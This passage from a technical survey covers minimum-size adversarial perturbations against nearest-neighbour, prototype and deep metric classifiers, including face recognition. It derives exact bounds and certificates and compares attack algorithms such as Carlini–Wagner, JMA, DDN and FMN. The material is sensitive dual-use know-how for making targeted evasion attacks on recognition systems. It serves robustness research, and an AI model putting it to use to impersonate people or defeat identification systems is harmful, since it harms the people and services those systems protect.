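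Wang and colleagues show that the smallest perturbation need not lie on a straight line from the input to some reference, contrary to an earlier paper's claim. They also show that the best perturbation along such a line can be larger than the minimum by any factor, which makes the programs worth solving. On MNIST, moving straight towards a nearby image of another digit needed an average $\ell_2$ perturbation of 1.851, while the true minimum averaged 1.491.

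### Bounds from above and below

A successful attack on any one target reference gives only an upper bound on the minimum perturbation size. A certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no perturbation below a certain size produces $t$, which requires ruling out every target reference.

Wang and colleagues obtain lower bounds from the dual of each quadratic program, a second optimisation problem whose every feasible solution gives a value no greater than the minimum of the original. The simplest dual solution considers one constraint at a time. To get closer to $a_j$ than to $a_i$, the input must at least reach the plane halfway between them. For a targeted attack, this gives

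$$m_t(z)\ \ge\ \min_{j:\,c_j=t}\ \max_{i:\,c_i\neq t}\ \frac{\max\bigl(0,\ \|z-a_j\|^2-\|z-a_i\|^2\bigr)}{2\,\|a_j-a_i\|_2},$$

where $m_t(z)$ is the minimum in the $\ell_2$ norm and the fraction is the distance from $z$ to the halfway plane. The attacker has to cross all the planes around $a_j$, hence the maximum, but can choose which target reference to approach, hence the minimum.

Evaluating this formula does not require solving an optimisation problem. In the example it gives 1.79 for C, which is exact because the nearest point on the farthest plane also satisfies the other constraint. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the denominator uses the $\ell_1$ distance between the references, and the bound is 1.33. This is below the true minimum of 1.5 because the attacker must satisfy two constraints at once and the formula accounts for only one.

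On MNIST, the lower bound for untargeted attacks averaged 1.370. Solving only the program for the nearest reference of another digit gave an average upper bound of 1.530. Together, the bounds estimate the average minimum perturbation to within about 12% without computing it exactly. Solving the programs for the ten nearest such references gave an average of 1.491, which matches the exact average to three decimals.

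### Voting, prototypes and other distances

Finding the exact smallest perturbation takes much more computation when the system takes a vote among the $k$ nearest references. Each cell then consists of the points that share the same set of $k$ nearest references. With $N$ references, there can be up to $\binom{N}{k}$ cells, and Yang and colleagues describe each one with $k(N-k)$ linear constraints. For 100 references, there are 100 cells when $k=1$, up to 161,700 when $k=3$ and up to about 75 million when $k=5$.

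A lower bound in the style of the formula above takes little compute for any $k$, but it becomes looser as $k$ grows. For telling zeros from eights, Wang and colleagues use only their quick bounds to place the average minimum perturbation between 2.27 and 2.49 for $k=1$, and between 2.18 and 3.79 for $k=9$.

Some systems replace stored examples with prototypes, which are reference points that training can move. The label rule is unchanged, so the quadratic programs still apply. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, Voráček and Hein (2022) worked out which combinations of classifier distance and perturbation norm make an exact solution feasible. In the table, "polynomial" means that a polynomial-time algorithm exists, and "NP-hard" means that none exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

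| Classifier's distance | $\ell_1$ perturbation | $\ell_2$ perturbation | $\ell_\infty$ perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | NP-hard | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| $\ell_2$ | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| $\ell_\infty$ | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The Euclidean row is easy because the points equidistant from two prototypes form a plane. With the other distances, they generally form a bent surface. The results are for untargeted attacks, but they also apply to targeted ones, because one can treat all labels other than $t$ as a single class. With two labels, the targeted and untargeted problems are the same.

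An older and simpler certificate needs nothing but the triangle inequality. Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann proved in 2020 that the smallest label-changing perturbation is at least half the difference between the distance to the nearest wrong prototype and the distance to the nearest correct one. Their proof covers distances that come from a norm or seminorm, and Voráček and Hein extended it to any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Its weakness shows up next to the distance to the halfway plane. Write $D_i$ and $D_j$ for the distances from the input to a correct and a wrong prototype, and $r$ for the distance between the two prototypes. Then

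$$\frac{D_j^2-D_i^2}{2r}\;=\;\frac{D_j-D_i}{2}\cdot\frac{D_j+D_i}{r}.$$

The left side is the distance to the plane, and the first factor on the right is the simple certificate. By the triangle inequality, the other factor is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if the input lies on the line segment between the prototypes. If the input is much farther from both prototypes than they are from each other, as is common in high dimensions, the simple certificate is much smaller than the distance to the plane.

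Voráček and Hein compared two lower bounds with the exact minimum perturbation on MNIST, using a model with 4,000 prototypes. In the $\ell_2$ norm, the half-difference certificate averaged 0.39, the bound from planes 1.86, and the exact minimum 1.99. Restricting the attacker to valid pixel values raised the bound from planes to 1.96. For another model, Saralajew and colleagues had certified 34.4% of test images against perturbations of up to 1.58. The exact calculation showed that the model was robust on 67.1% of them.

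The attacker can also compute exact solutions for one kind of learned metric, the Mahalanobis distance. This distance weights and combines the input coordinates before comparing them, which amounts to a linear embedding $f(x)=Gx$ for some matrix $G$. The conditions that define a cell are still linear in $\delta$ when the embedding is $G(z+\delta)$, so the attacker can solve the same quadratic programs with different coefficients.

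### Why a deep network breaks the method

A deep network replaces $G(z+\delta)$ with a nonlinear $f(z+\delta)$, so the conditions are no longer linear in $\delta$. A descent solver may then stop at a perturbation that is only locally the smallest.

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass positive values through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. These networks still allow an exact search in principle. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear function, and the attacker's problem is again a quadratic program. But a network with 1,000 such units has up to $2^{1000}$ patterns. Mixed-integer solvers, which represent each unit's state with a variable that must be 0 or 1, can rule out many patterns at once, but not enough for networks of practical size. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that the problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks, and Voráček and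 Hein note that finding exact minima is feasible only for very small ones.

Many metric models end by dividing the embedding by its length, but this need not make the problem harder. If the reference embeddings also have length 1, every boundary between cells passes through the origin, so the division can't move an embedding into a different cell. A solver can therefore apply the nearest-reference rule to the embedding before this division.

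Voráček and Hein instead treat the embedding as the input and certify distances there. They use LPIPS, which measures visual similarity by comparing the internal activations of a fixed image network. LPIPS is an ordinary Euclidean distance in its embedding space, so all their bounds apply. They also tighten the bounds by using the fixed lengths and nonnegative coordinates of real embeddings. Their classifier labels 80.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. At the LPIPS radius used in earlier work, they certify 40.5% of the images, while an earlier network trained to resist LPIPS attacks withstood an actual attack on only 9.8%.

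The same classifier is fragile to small pixel changes. Attacks that changed every colour value by at most 2/255 reduced its accuracy to 23%, and attacks of up to 8/255 reduced it to 0%. The certificates are correct, but they hold only while the embedding moves less than a set distance, and they don't establish how far a given pixel change can move it.

### The cheapest perturbation for a linearised network

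One way to estimate that exchange rate is to replace the network with its best linear approximation near the input. This is the basis of JMA, the attack by Tondi and colleagues. For an input with $n$ values and an embedding with $q$ coordinates, the Jacobian $J$ is the $q\times n$ matrix of partial derivatives of $f$ at $z$. Entry $(i,k)$ gives the rate at which embedding coordinate $i$ changes with input value $k$. For a small perturbation,

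$$f(z+\delta)\approx f(z)+J\delta .$$

Suppose the attacker wants to shift the embedding by a particular vector $d$. The input has far more values than the embedding, so many perturbations satisfy $J\delta=d$. If $J$ has full rank, meaning that no row is a combination of the others, the shortest is

$$\delta^*(d)=J^T(JJ^T)^{-1}d .$$

To see why, note that multiplying by $J$ gives $d$, as required. Any other solution has the form $\delta^*+v$ with $Jv=0$. The two parts are perpendicular, since $\delta^*\cdot v=d^T(JJ^T)^{-1}Jv=0$, so adding $v$ can only increase the length. (Tondi and colleagues give a different proof, which relies on $J^TJ$ being positive definite. That is impossible when the input has more values than the embedding, but the formula is correct.) The squared length of this perturbation is

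$$\|\delta^*(d)\|_2^2=d^T(JJ^T)^{-1}d .$$

This is the squared cost of the shift. Shifts in directions to which the network is sensitive are cheap, and others are expensive.

The attacker doesn't need a particular $d$, only one that ends in the target region. For a single target reference, the allowed shifts satisfy a list of linear conditions, $Hd\le h$. When the embeddings have length 1, the condition for being closer to the target's reference embedding $p_j$ than to another reference embedding $p_i$ is

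$$(p_i-p_j)\cdot d\ \le\ f(z)\cdot(p_j-p_i).$$

The remaining problem is to minimise $\tfrac12 d^T(JJ^T)^{-1}d$ subject to $Hd\le h$. Its dual has one variable $\lambda_i\ge0$ for each condition:

$$\lambda^*=\arg\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \tfrac12\lambda^T HJJ^TH^T\lambda+h^T\lambda,\qquad \delta^*=-J^TH^T\lambda^* .$$

This is a non-negative least squares problem, a standard type with fast solvers. A variable $\lambda_i$ is positive only if the best shift ends exactly on the corresponding side of the cell.

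As an example, take

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

and a target region with one side, $0.6\,d_1+0.8\,d_2\ge1$. The nearest point of the region, measured in embedding space, is the shift $(0.6,\,0.8)$, of length 1. To produce it, the attacker needs $\delta=(0.3,\,1.6)$, of length 1.63. Most of that goes on the second coordinate, which the network barely responds to.

The dual has a single variable, $\lambda$. Here $HJJ^TH^T=0.36\cdot4+0.64\cdot0.25=1.6$ and $h=-1$, so the function to minimise is $0.8\lambda^2-\lambda$, which is smallest at $\lambda=0.625$. This gives $\delta^*=(0.75,\,0.25)$, of length 0.79. This perturbation is less than half as long as the previous one, but it shifts the embedding by $(1.5,\,0.125)$, about 1.5 times as far.

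So an attack that aims for the nearest point in embedding space can use a much larger perturbation than necessary. The excess depends on how unevenly the network responds, which we measure by $\kappa$, the ratio of the largest to the smallest amount by which $J$ stretches the directions it responds to. For a region bounded by a single hyperplane, Kantorovich's inequality implies that the perturbation is at most $\tfrac12(\kappa+1/\kappa)$ times the minimum. In the example $\kappa=4$, so the limit is 2.1 and the actual factor is 2.06. With $\kappa=100$, the perturbation could be about 50 times the minimum.

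Tondi and colleagues derived the method for classifiers that give each label a fixed code vector and choose the label with the closest code. Mathematically, this is the nearest-reference rule with one reference per label. If a person has several reference photographs, the attacker does the calculation once for each and keeps the smallest perturbation. The derivation assumes that all codes have the same length, but only to simplify the conditions. If the lengths differ, $\tfrac12(\|p_i\|^2-\|p_j\|^2)$ must be added to the right-hand side of each condition.

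Tondi and colleagues checked the full-rank assumption experimentally for their networks, but it always fails for embeddings of length 1. An embedding on a sphere can't move directly away from the centre, so $f(z)^TJ=0$ and $JJ^T$ has no inverse. However, the final formula for $\delta^*$ doesn't contain the inverse and still works if some shift meets the conditions. Alternatively, the attacker can linearise the unnormalised output.

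The assumption that $\delta$ is small matters most, because the linear approximation can overestimate or underestimate the change needed. Suppose a network computes $f(x)=x^2$ and the input is $x=1$, where the derivative is 2. To raise the output from 1 to 4, the linearised method adds 1.5 to the input, although 1 is enough. To lower the output to 0.25, it subtracts 0.375, but the output only falls to 0.39, so the attack fails. The method also applies the limits on pixel values only at the end, by clipping the result.

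JMA's solution is therefore exact for the linearised problem. For the real problem, it gives an upper bound only if the perturbed input receives the label $t$, and it never gives a lower bound. When one step isn't enough, the attacker has to recompute the Jacobian and continue, so JMA is iterative in practice.

### A lower bound from the Lipschitz constant

To prove that no small perturbation works, one needs a limit on the network's sensitivity that holds everywhere. A network is $L$-Lipschitz if

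$$\|f(x)-f(z)\|_2\ \le\ L\,\mu(x-z)$$

for all inputs $x$ and $z$, where $\mu$ is the norm that measures the perturbation. With $L=10$, a change of size 0.01 moves the embedding by at most 0.1.

Panum and colleagues use this property in a lemma about the nearest reference. Suppose that $f(z)$ is closer to reference embedding $p_i$ than to any other by more than a margin $s$. If $L\le s/(2\varepsilon)$, then $p_i$ remains the nearest reference after any perturbation of size up to $\varepsilon$. For the proof, let $x$ be the perturbed input and $p_j$ any other reference embedding. Then

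$$\begin{aligned}\|f(x)-p_i\|&\le\|f(z)-p_i\|+L\varepsilon\\&<\|f(z)-p_j\|-s+L\varepsilon\\&\le\|f(x)-p_j\|+2L\varepsilon-s\\&\le\|f(x)-p_j\| .\end{aligned}$$

The first and third lines follow from the triangle inequality and the Lipschitz property, the second from the margin, and the last from $2L\varepsilon\le s$. The factor of 2 is there because the perturbation can move the embedding away from $p_i$ and towards $p_j$ at the same time.

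The lemma guarantees more than the label requires. If Ana has two almost identical reference photographs, $s$ is close to zero, although switching between them wouldn't change the name that the system returns. A targeted version can ignore such pairs. Let $D_0$ be the distance from $f(z)$ to the nearest reference of the present label, and $D_t$ the distance to the nearest reference of the target. A perturbation $\delta$ moves the embedding by at most $L\mu(\delta)$, so afterwards the target's nearest reference is at least $D_t-L\mu(\delta)$ away and the present label's is at most $D_0+L\mu(\delta)$ away. The system can return $t$ only if the target's reference is at least as close, which requires $D_t-L\mu(\delta)\le D_0+L\mu(\delta)$, or

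$$\mu(\delta)\ \ge\ \frac{D_t-D_0}{2L}.$$

With distances of 1.0 and 0.4 and $L=10$, any successful perturbation has size at least 0.03. The bound depends on the target, and is 0.05 for someone whose nearest photograph is at distance 1.4.

The same argument applies to the other decision rules. Under the centroid rule, $D_t$ and $D_0$ are the distances to the two average embeddings. Verification uses only one distance, so the factor of 2 disappears. If the squared distance to the reference photograph must fall below $\tau$, then $\mu(\delta)\ge(D_t-\sqrt\tau)/L$. For $D_t=1.4$, $\tau=1.1$ and $L=10$, the bound is 0.035.

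Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, state the principle for any decision rule. If the label survives every movement of size up to $\varepsilon$ in the embedding, it survives every perturbation of size up to $\varepsilon/L$ in the input. They call the theorem "somewhat trivial", but it lets us use a better estimate of $\varepsilon$. The half-difference certificate underestimates the distance to the halfway plane, so using that distance gives a tighter bound. Suppose Ana and Ben have one photograph each, at distances of 0.4 and 1.0 from the input's embedding, and the two references are 0.8 apart. The halfway plane is $(1.0^2-0.4^2)/(2\cdot0.8)=0.525$ from the input's embedding, so the bound for Ben rises from 0.03 to 0.0525.

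### Why Lipschitz bounds are often loose

Even the tighter bound, 0.0525, is tiny. Changing one colour value of one pixel by about 13 of its 255 steps gives an $\ell_2$ perturbation of that size. If attacks on such a photograph needed a perturbation of size 1, the bound would be correct but too far below that size to be of much use.

Much of the looseness comes from $L$, which measures the network's sensitivity at the input and in the direction where it is greatest. The attack may start from a different input and may have to move the embedding in a different direction. In the JMA example, the largest stretch is 2 and the target region is 1 away, so the Lipschitz bound is 0.5. The true minimum for that linear map is 0.79, because the most sensitive direction doesn't point straight at the target region. For a deep network, the most sensitive input may also look nothing like a photograph.

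Nobody can compute $L$ exactly for a realistic network either. Khan and colleagues cite a proof that this is NP-hard even for two layers. Multiplying the largest stretch of each layer gives a simple upper bound on $L$, but these maxima rarely occur together. Ten layers that can each double a distance give a bound of 1,024, even if no perturbation is doubled by all ten.

Sampling has the opposite problem, because it can only underestimate $L$. One perturbs many images at random, records how far their embeddings move, and takes the largest stretch. Dividing by an underestimate gives a bound that is too high, so it certifies nothing. The error can be enormous in high dimensions. Suppose that a network stretches one direction by a factor of 10 and ignores all the others. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, it would stretch random noise by a factor of only about 0.026, whereas an attacker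 would perturb the image along that one direction and get the full factor of 10.

Khan and colleagues penalized their networks during training whenever random noise moved an embedding by more than 0.032 times the size of the noise. After training, 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% of those on CIFAR-10 still exceeded this limit, and the average ratio on CIFAR-10 was 0.081. They conclude that $\varepsilon/L$ is not a certified radius for their models, and describe the robustness they measured as empirical.

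Lowering $L$ doesn't necessarily raise the bound, because it can also shrink the distances between embeddings. For example, dividing every embedding by 10 divides $L$, $D_t$ and $D_0$ by 10, so the bound stays the same. Fixing the embeddings to length 1 prevents this rescaling, but it also limits the half-difference bound to at most $1/L$, because two points on the unit sphere are at most 2 apart.

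Wang and colleagues tested classifiers on MNIST with both an attack and a verification method, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1. An ordinary convolutional network was wrong on 81.7% of images under the attack. The verification method could not prove any image safe, so the true error rate was between 81.7% and 100%. For a nearest-neighbour classifier on raw pixels, the lower bound from the attack and the upper bound from verification were both 27.1%.

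Training a network to be easier to certify narrows the gap between certificates and attacks but does not close it. Voráček and Hein compare five such networks on MNIST at an $\ell_2$ size of 1.58. The best of them had certificates for 62.8% of images, while attacks failed on 81.9%. Their own prototype classifier, for which they could compute the minimum exactly, withstood every perturbation of that size on 73.0%. These results are for untargeted attacks on classifiers of small digit images. Panum and colleagues' lemma applies to deep metric models, but they report no value of $L$ for the networks they trained, so the lemma gives no numerical bound on how large a perturbation those networks can withstand.

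## Algorithms for deep networks and tests of how well they minimise

The practical way to estimate the smallest perturbation for a deep metric model is to search for one, and a better search gives a tighter upper bound. Most searches use gradient descent, which computes how a small change to each pixel would affect some quantity, changes all the pixels slightly to lower that quantity, and repeats.

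For that quantity, attackers use a continuous penalty that falls as the input gets closer to receiving the target label. They can't use the label itself. In the two-dimensional example, the input $(1,0)$ has the label A, and so does every point less than 1 away from it. A small step in any direction leaves the label unchanged, so the derivative is zero and doesn't show where C's region lies. At the edge of the region the label jumps, so it has no derivative there. *Fairness Properties of Face Recognition and Obfuscation Systems* (Rosenberg, Tang and colleagues, 2021) calls the label constraint for metric models intractable for this kind of search.

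### The penalty method of 2013

Szegedy and colleagues add the penalty to the size of the perturbation and minimise the sum:

$$\min_r\ c\,\|r\|+\text{loss}(x+r,\,l)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m .$$

The loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the target label $l$, so it is close to zero when the network is confident in $l$. The attack minimises the sum with L-BFGS, a standard method that estimates curvature from successive gradients and can keep every pixel within its limits.

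The weight $c$ sets the penalty on the perturbation's size relative to the loss. If $c$ is too large, the best solution is to leave the image almost unchanged, and the attack fails. If $c$ is too small, the perturbation is much larger than it needs to be to change the label. Szegedy and colleagues run the minimisation for several values of $c$ and look for the "minimum $c>0$" at which the attack succeeds. This appears to be backwards, because $c$ multiplies the size, so the smallest perturbation comes from the largest $c$ that still works.

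They note that the method would be exact if the loss were convex. Strictly, exactness also requires the loss to cross some fixed level exactly where the label changes. Cross-entropy does this with two labels but not with more. With three labels, the model predicts the target at a probability of 40% if the others have 30% each, but not at 45% if one of the others has 55%.

Even so, the method is far more effective than random noise. On small networks for MNIST digits, it reduced accuracy to zero with a root-mean-square pixel change of about 0.06. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 16 times as large, left 51% of the digits correctly labelled.

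### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner put the weight on the penalty instead, so that a larger weight means more effort to change the label. With $\lambda$ for that weight, their attack solves

$$\min_\delta\ \|\delta\|_2^2+\lambda\,g(x+\delta),$$

where $g$ should be zero or less exactly when the network returns the target label. They compared seven candidates for $g$ on 1,000 MNIST attacks. The table shows four of them, with randomly chosen targets. The average sizes include only successful attacks.

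| Penalty | Success rate | Average $\ell_2$ size |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy of the target | 100% | 4.35 |
| Shortfall of the target's probability from one half | 55% | 4.03 |
| Largest other probability minus the target's | 44% | 3.22 |
| Largest other logit minus the target's | 100% | 3.47 |

The last two penalties use the same formula, but one applies it to probabilities and the other to logits, the scores from which the network computes those probabilities. Probabilities barely change while the network is confident in the original label. For one penalty based on the target's probability, Carlini and Wagner found that the gradient was about half a million times larger at the nearest adversarial example than at the original image. A weight large enough to start the search is therefore far too large near the decision boundary. Logits change almost linearly between the original image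 and the adversarial example, so a single weight can work for the whole search.

Cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, always succeeded but needed perturbations a quarter larger than the logit gap did. Carlini and Wagner therefore chose the logit gap. With $Z_i$ for the logit of class $i$, the penalty in the final attack is

$$g(x')=\max\Bigl(\max_{i\ne t}Z_i(x')-Z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\Bigr).$$

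The inner difference is the margin by which the target label trails the strongest other label. The confidence $\kappa$ sets how far ahead the target must get before the penalty stops falling. With $\kappa=0$, going beyond the boundary does not lower the penalty. A positive $\kappa$ produces a larger perturbation, which is more likely to work on a different network but no longer estimates the minimum.

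The attack keeps pixel values valid through a change of variables, writing each pixel of the perturbed image as $x'_i=\tfrac12(\tanh w_i+1)$ and searching over $w_i$, which can take any value. Since $\tanh$ lies between $-1$ and 1, the pixel always stays between 0 and 1. One alternative is to clip the pixels after every step, which disrupts optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Another is to clip them inside the penalty, but then a pixel that has gone beyond its limit has a zero derivative and can get stuck there. For the logit gap, the change of variables and clipping after every step gave almost the same average perturbation size (3.47 and 3.41), while clipping inside the penalty gave 4.11. With the change of variables, very dark and very bright pixels respond slowly, because the derivative of $x'_i$ with respect to $w_i$ is $2x'_i(1-x'_i)$, which is 0.5 for a mid-grey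 pixel but only 0.02 for a nearly black one at 0.01.

The attack finds the weight $\lambda$ by binary search, raising it after a failure and lowering it after a success. On MNIST, attacks rarely succeeded with a weight below 0.1, and always succeeded above 1 but with larger perturbations. Carlini and Wagner keep the smallest weight that works. The resulting perturbation was within 5% of the best found at any weight in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. That comparison tests only the choice of weight, so it would not show whether every run got stuck in the same poor solution.

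Gradient descent can get stuck because it only makes local improvements. Carlini and Wagner therefore restart it from random points around the original image, no further away than the best adversarial example found so far.

Saving the result as an image file is a further obstacle, because files usually store each colour value in steps of 1/255. In a 224 by 224 colour image, a perturbation that changes every value by just under half a step has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 0.76, yet rounding removes it. Carlini and Wagner round their results and, where rounding breaks the attack, repair it by changing one pixel value at a time, which never failed in their tests.

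They built a separate attack for the $\ell_0$ norm, which counts changed pixels and so has no useful gradient. The attack runs the $\ell_2$ attack, fixes the pixels that matter least at their original values, and repeats with those that remain. It stops when it can't reduce the remaining set any further, although a smaller set might exist.

Results on defensive distillation, a training method meant to make networks robust, show how much a better search matters. Distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The new attacks succeeded on every image, so the low rate had reflected weak attacks rather than a robust network. On the MNIST network, attacks using the logit gap needed an average perturbation of 1.94 for the easiest target, 3.47 for a random target and 6.03 for the hardest, which they still always reached.

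### The margin for a metric model

A metric model has no logits, but its distances can take their place. Under the nearest-reference rule, the target wins when its closest reference is closer than anyone else's. The corresponding margin is

$$g(x')=\min_{j:\,c_j=t}\|f(x')-p_j\|^2\;-\;\min_{i:\,c_i\ne t}\|f(x')-p_i\|^2 ,$$

where $p_i$ is the embedding of reference $i$ and $c_i$ its label. It is negative exactly when the nearest reference has the label $t$. (Squaring the distances makes the algebra simpler and does not affect the sign.) The attack then minimises $\|\delta\|_2^2+\lambda\max(g(z+\delta),-\kappa)$, with the same change of variables and search over $\lambda$ as before.

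When embeddings have length 1, this is twice the Carlini–Wagner margin, with each person's logit being the largest dot product $f(x')\cdot p_i$ over their references. The margin is the largest logit among the other people minus the target's logit. This involves no softmax, so it avoids the flat probabilities that hampered some of the candidates above.

In the two-dimensional example, C has references at $(0,6)$ and $(2,4)$. At the input $(1,0)$, the squared distance to the nearer one is 17 and the squared distance to A is 1, so the margin is 16. Near the input, it equals

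$$g=16-4\delta_1-8\delta_2 .$$

With $\kappa=0$ and a weight below 0.4, the best solution is $\delta=\lambda(2,4)$. At $\lambda=0.25$, the attack moves the input to $(1.5,\,1)$, which is still labelled A. At $\lambda=0.4$, it reaches $\delta=(0.8,\,1.6)$, the exact minimum of size 1.79, and every larger weight gives the same solution. For a deep network, large weights do worse because gradient descent doesn't find the overall best solution. Its first steps go in the direction that lowers the penalty fastest, and it may end up in a more distant part of the target region.

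This attack moves the embedding in a different direction from one that tries to match the target's embedding. The gradient of the margin is $2J^T(p_i-p_j)$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the embedding with respect to the pixels, $p_j$ is the nearest target reference and $p_i$ is the nearest other reference. Descent therefore pushes the embedding in the direction from $p_i$ to $p_j$. In the example, that direction leads straight to the boundary, whereas heading for C's reference took a slightly larger perturbation of 1.83.

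The attack can also get stuck on a larger change than necessary when the target person has several references. Suppose the input is again $(1,0)$, with A at $(0,0)$ as the only rival, and the target's references are at $(-3,0)$ and $(5.5,0)$. The first reference is closer to the input (4 against 4.5), so an attack that follows the margin moves the input left. It crosses the boundary at $-1.5$, after a change of 2.5. Moving right would have taken a change of only 1.75, because the input already lies on that side of A. It is safer to run the attack once for each target reference and keep the smallest result, as in the exact method for raw inputs.

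Tondi and colleagues criticise the Carlini–Wagner attack for using only two logits at a time, which they say makes it greedy and slow. They consider it well suited to ordinary classifiers, but their objection applies more strongly to metric models, where all references share the same embedding coordinates. A step away from Ana's reference may bring the embedding closer to Ben's, and the attack accounts for Ben's reference only once it has become the nearest rival. Their own attack handles all the conditions together, but it does so for a linearised network.

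Other decision rules need only small changes. Under the centroid rule, the average embeddings replace the references. If the target must also come within a squared distance $\tau$, the penalty becomes the larger of the margin and the amount by which the distance to the nearest target reference exceeds $\tau$. The confidence $\kappa$ must suit the scale of the embeddings. Chandrasekaran and colleagues test values up to 13 in *Face-Off*, using ordinary rather than squared distances. When embeddings have length 1, two such distances differ by at most 2, so no perturbation could achieve a margin of 13.

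### Correcting Face-Off's hinge loss

Chandrasekaran and colleagues adapted the Carlini–Wagner margin to face recognition in 2020. With $d'(x',A_y)$ for the average distance from the perturbed photograph's embedding to those of the references labelled $y$, the preprint by Chandrasekaran and colleagues defines

$$G(x',t)=\max\Bigl(0,\ d'(x',A_t)-\max_{y\ne t}d'(x',A_y)+\kappa\Bigr)$$

and requires $G<0$. No perturbation can meet this condition, because a quantity clipped at zero is never negative. The version that Chandrasekaran and colleagues published in 2021 requires $G\le0$, which is possible.

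The published version keeps the second maximum, however, which should be a minimum, as the two-dimensional example showed. So do Rosenberg and colleagues, who use centroids instead of average distances. The slip probably comes from translating logits into distances, since a strong rival has a large logit but a small distance. As printed, with $\kappa=0$, even a target ranked 999th in a gallery of 1,000 people would satisfy the condition. The correct condition is

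$$d'(x',A_t)-\min_{y\ne t}d'(x',A_y)+\kappa\ \le\ 0 .$$

This makes the target's average distance the smallest. If a system uses the nearest-reference or centroid rule, the attacker should replace $d'$ with that rule's distance.

The slip may not have affected the experiments. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe $\kappa$ as the separation from the source label's samples, and the only image sets they list for computing the loss are those of the source and the target. In the instructions for their code, they also ask users of the hinge loss to provide a set of their own faces. When the source is the only label besides the target, the maximum and minimum are the same. An attack built this way makes the photograph resemble the target more than the source, but someone else in the gallery could still rank first.

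The Face-Off perturbations are also likely to be looser upper bounds than Carlini and Wagner's. The longest attack in Face-Off's table of settings takes 800 gradient steps for each of 15 weights, or 12,000 in total. Carlini and Wagner took 10,000 steps for each of 20 weights, or 200,000 in total, although they found that 1,000 steps per weight usually came close to the final result.

### Solvers that adjust the size during the search

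*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced the DDN attack to reduce this computation. DDN uses the gradient only to choose the perturbation's direction, and sets the length separately. After each step, it rescales the perturbation to a chosen length, which it reduces if the last attempt succeeded and increases if it failed. Suppose the direction in the example is already right, the length starts at 2 and each change is 5%. The attack succeeds at 2, 1.9 and 1.81, fails at 1.71, and succeeds again at 1.80. It then stays near the true minimum of 1.79, and the attacker keeps the shortest successful perturbation. DDN needs no weight $\lambda$, and because it uses only the gradient's direction, it works the same whether the penalty is steep or nearly flat.

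The Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) attack extends this idea to the $\ell_0$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms. Until it finds a successful perturbation, it estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the margin by the dual norm of the margin's gradient ($\ell_2$ for an $\ell_2$ perturbation, $\ell_1$ for an $\ell_\infty$ one). In the example, this gives $16/\sqrt{4^2+8^2}=1.79$ for $\ell_2$, which is exact, and $16/12=1.33$ for $\ell_\infty$, which is below the true minimum of 1.5. After a success, FMN tries smaller perturbation sizes, in steps that shrink as the run goes on.

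Primal-dual methods keep the weight $\lambda$ but adjust it during the search. They alternate between a descent step on the perturbation and an update of the weight, which rises while the margin is positive and falls once it is negative. In the example, suppose the solver finds the best perturbation for the current weight, then adds 0.01 times the margin to that weight. The weight starts at zero, goes to 0.16, 0.256 and 0.314, and settles at 0.4, which gives the exact minimum. PDPGD, one of these methods, treats the norm separately from the margin. This is useful for $\ell_\infty$, where the gradient of the norm affects only the largest entry of the perturbation. PDPGD instead shrinks the whole perturbation with a proximal step, which finds the best compromise between a smaller norm and staying close to the current perturbation.

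ALMA, an augmented Lagrangian method, adds a second penalty that grows with the square of the violation, which allows larger updates to the weight. If the plain method in the example added 0.1 times the margin, the weight would keep alternating between 0 and 1.6. With a squared penalty of matching strength, the same update gives weights of 0.32, 0.384 and 0.397. In this textbook form, the solver minimises fully before each update. ALMA instead takes a single gradient step between updates, so one run replaces the binary search.

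APGD-min, which Scionis and colleagues introduced in 2026, converts a strong fixed-budget attack, APGD, into a minimum-norm one. APGD takes gradient steps within a fixed limit on perturbation size and halves the step length at checkpoints when progress stalls. APGD-min adjusts this limit for each image. It starts from a gradient-based estimate of the distance to the boundary, then shrinks the limit towards the size of the best perturbation found when the attack succeeds and expands it when the attack fails. The step length changes in proportion to the limit. When APGD-min halves the step length at a checkpoint, it also returns to the best adversarial example so far.

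All five solvers need only a continuous penalty, its gradient and a way to check whether the attack has succeeded, so an attacker can use the metric margin in any of them.

### Measuring how close the solvers come

The minimum for a deep network is unknown, so researchers compare solvers with one another. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers with the same limit on queries. A query is one forward or backward pass through the network, so an ordinary gradient step takes two queries. The benchmark counts the queries itself, stops an attack that exceeds the limit, and keeps the smallest successful perturbation, because many implementations return only the last one, which may be larger. Cinà and colleagues found five programming errors. They also found significant differences between implementations of the same attack, so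 a reported perturbation size depends on the software as well as the algorithm.

For each image, AttackBench takes the smallest perturbation that any attack found. Together, these sizes form an empirical frontier, with which it compares each attack over the whole range of budgets. Let $U_a$ be the area under the curve of robust accuracy against budget for attack $a$, and $U_*$ the same area for the frontier. Both run up to $\varepsilon_0$, the budget at which the frontier reaches zero accuracy. With $\rho$ for the accuracy on unperturbed images, the optimality of the attack is

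$$\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-U_a}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-U_*}.$$

An attack that matches the frontier on every image scores 1. Suppose the model labels four images correctly and the best known perturbations have sizes 0.4, 0.9, 1.1 and 3.0. Then $\varepsilon_0=3$ and $U_*$ is the average, 1.35. An attack that finds perturbations of sizes 0.5, 0.9, 1.5 and 3.0 has an average of 1.475, so its optimality is $1.525/1.65$, or 92%.

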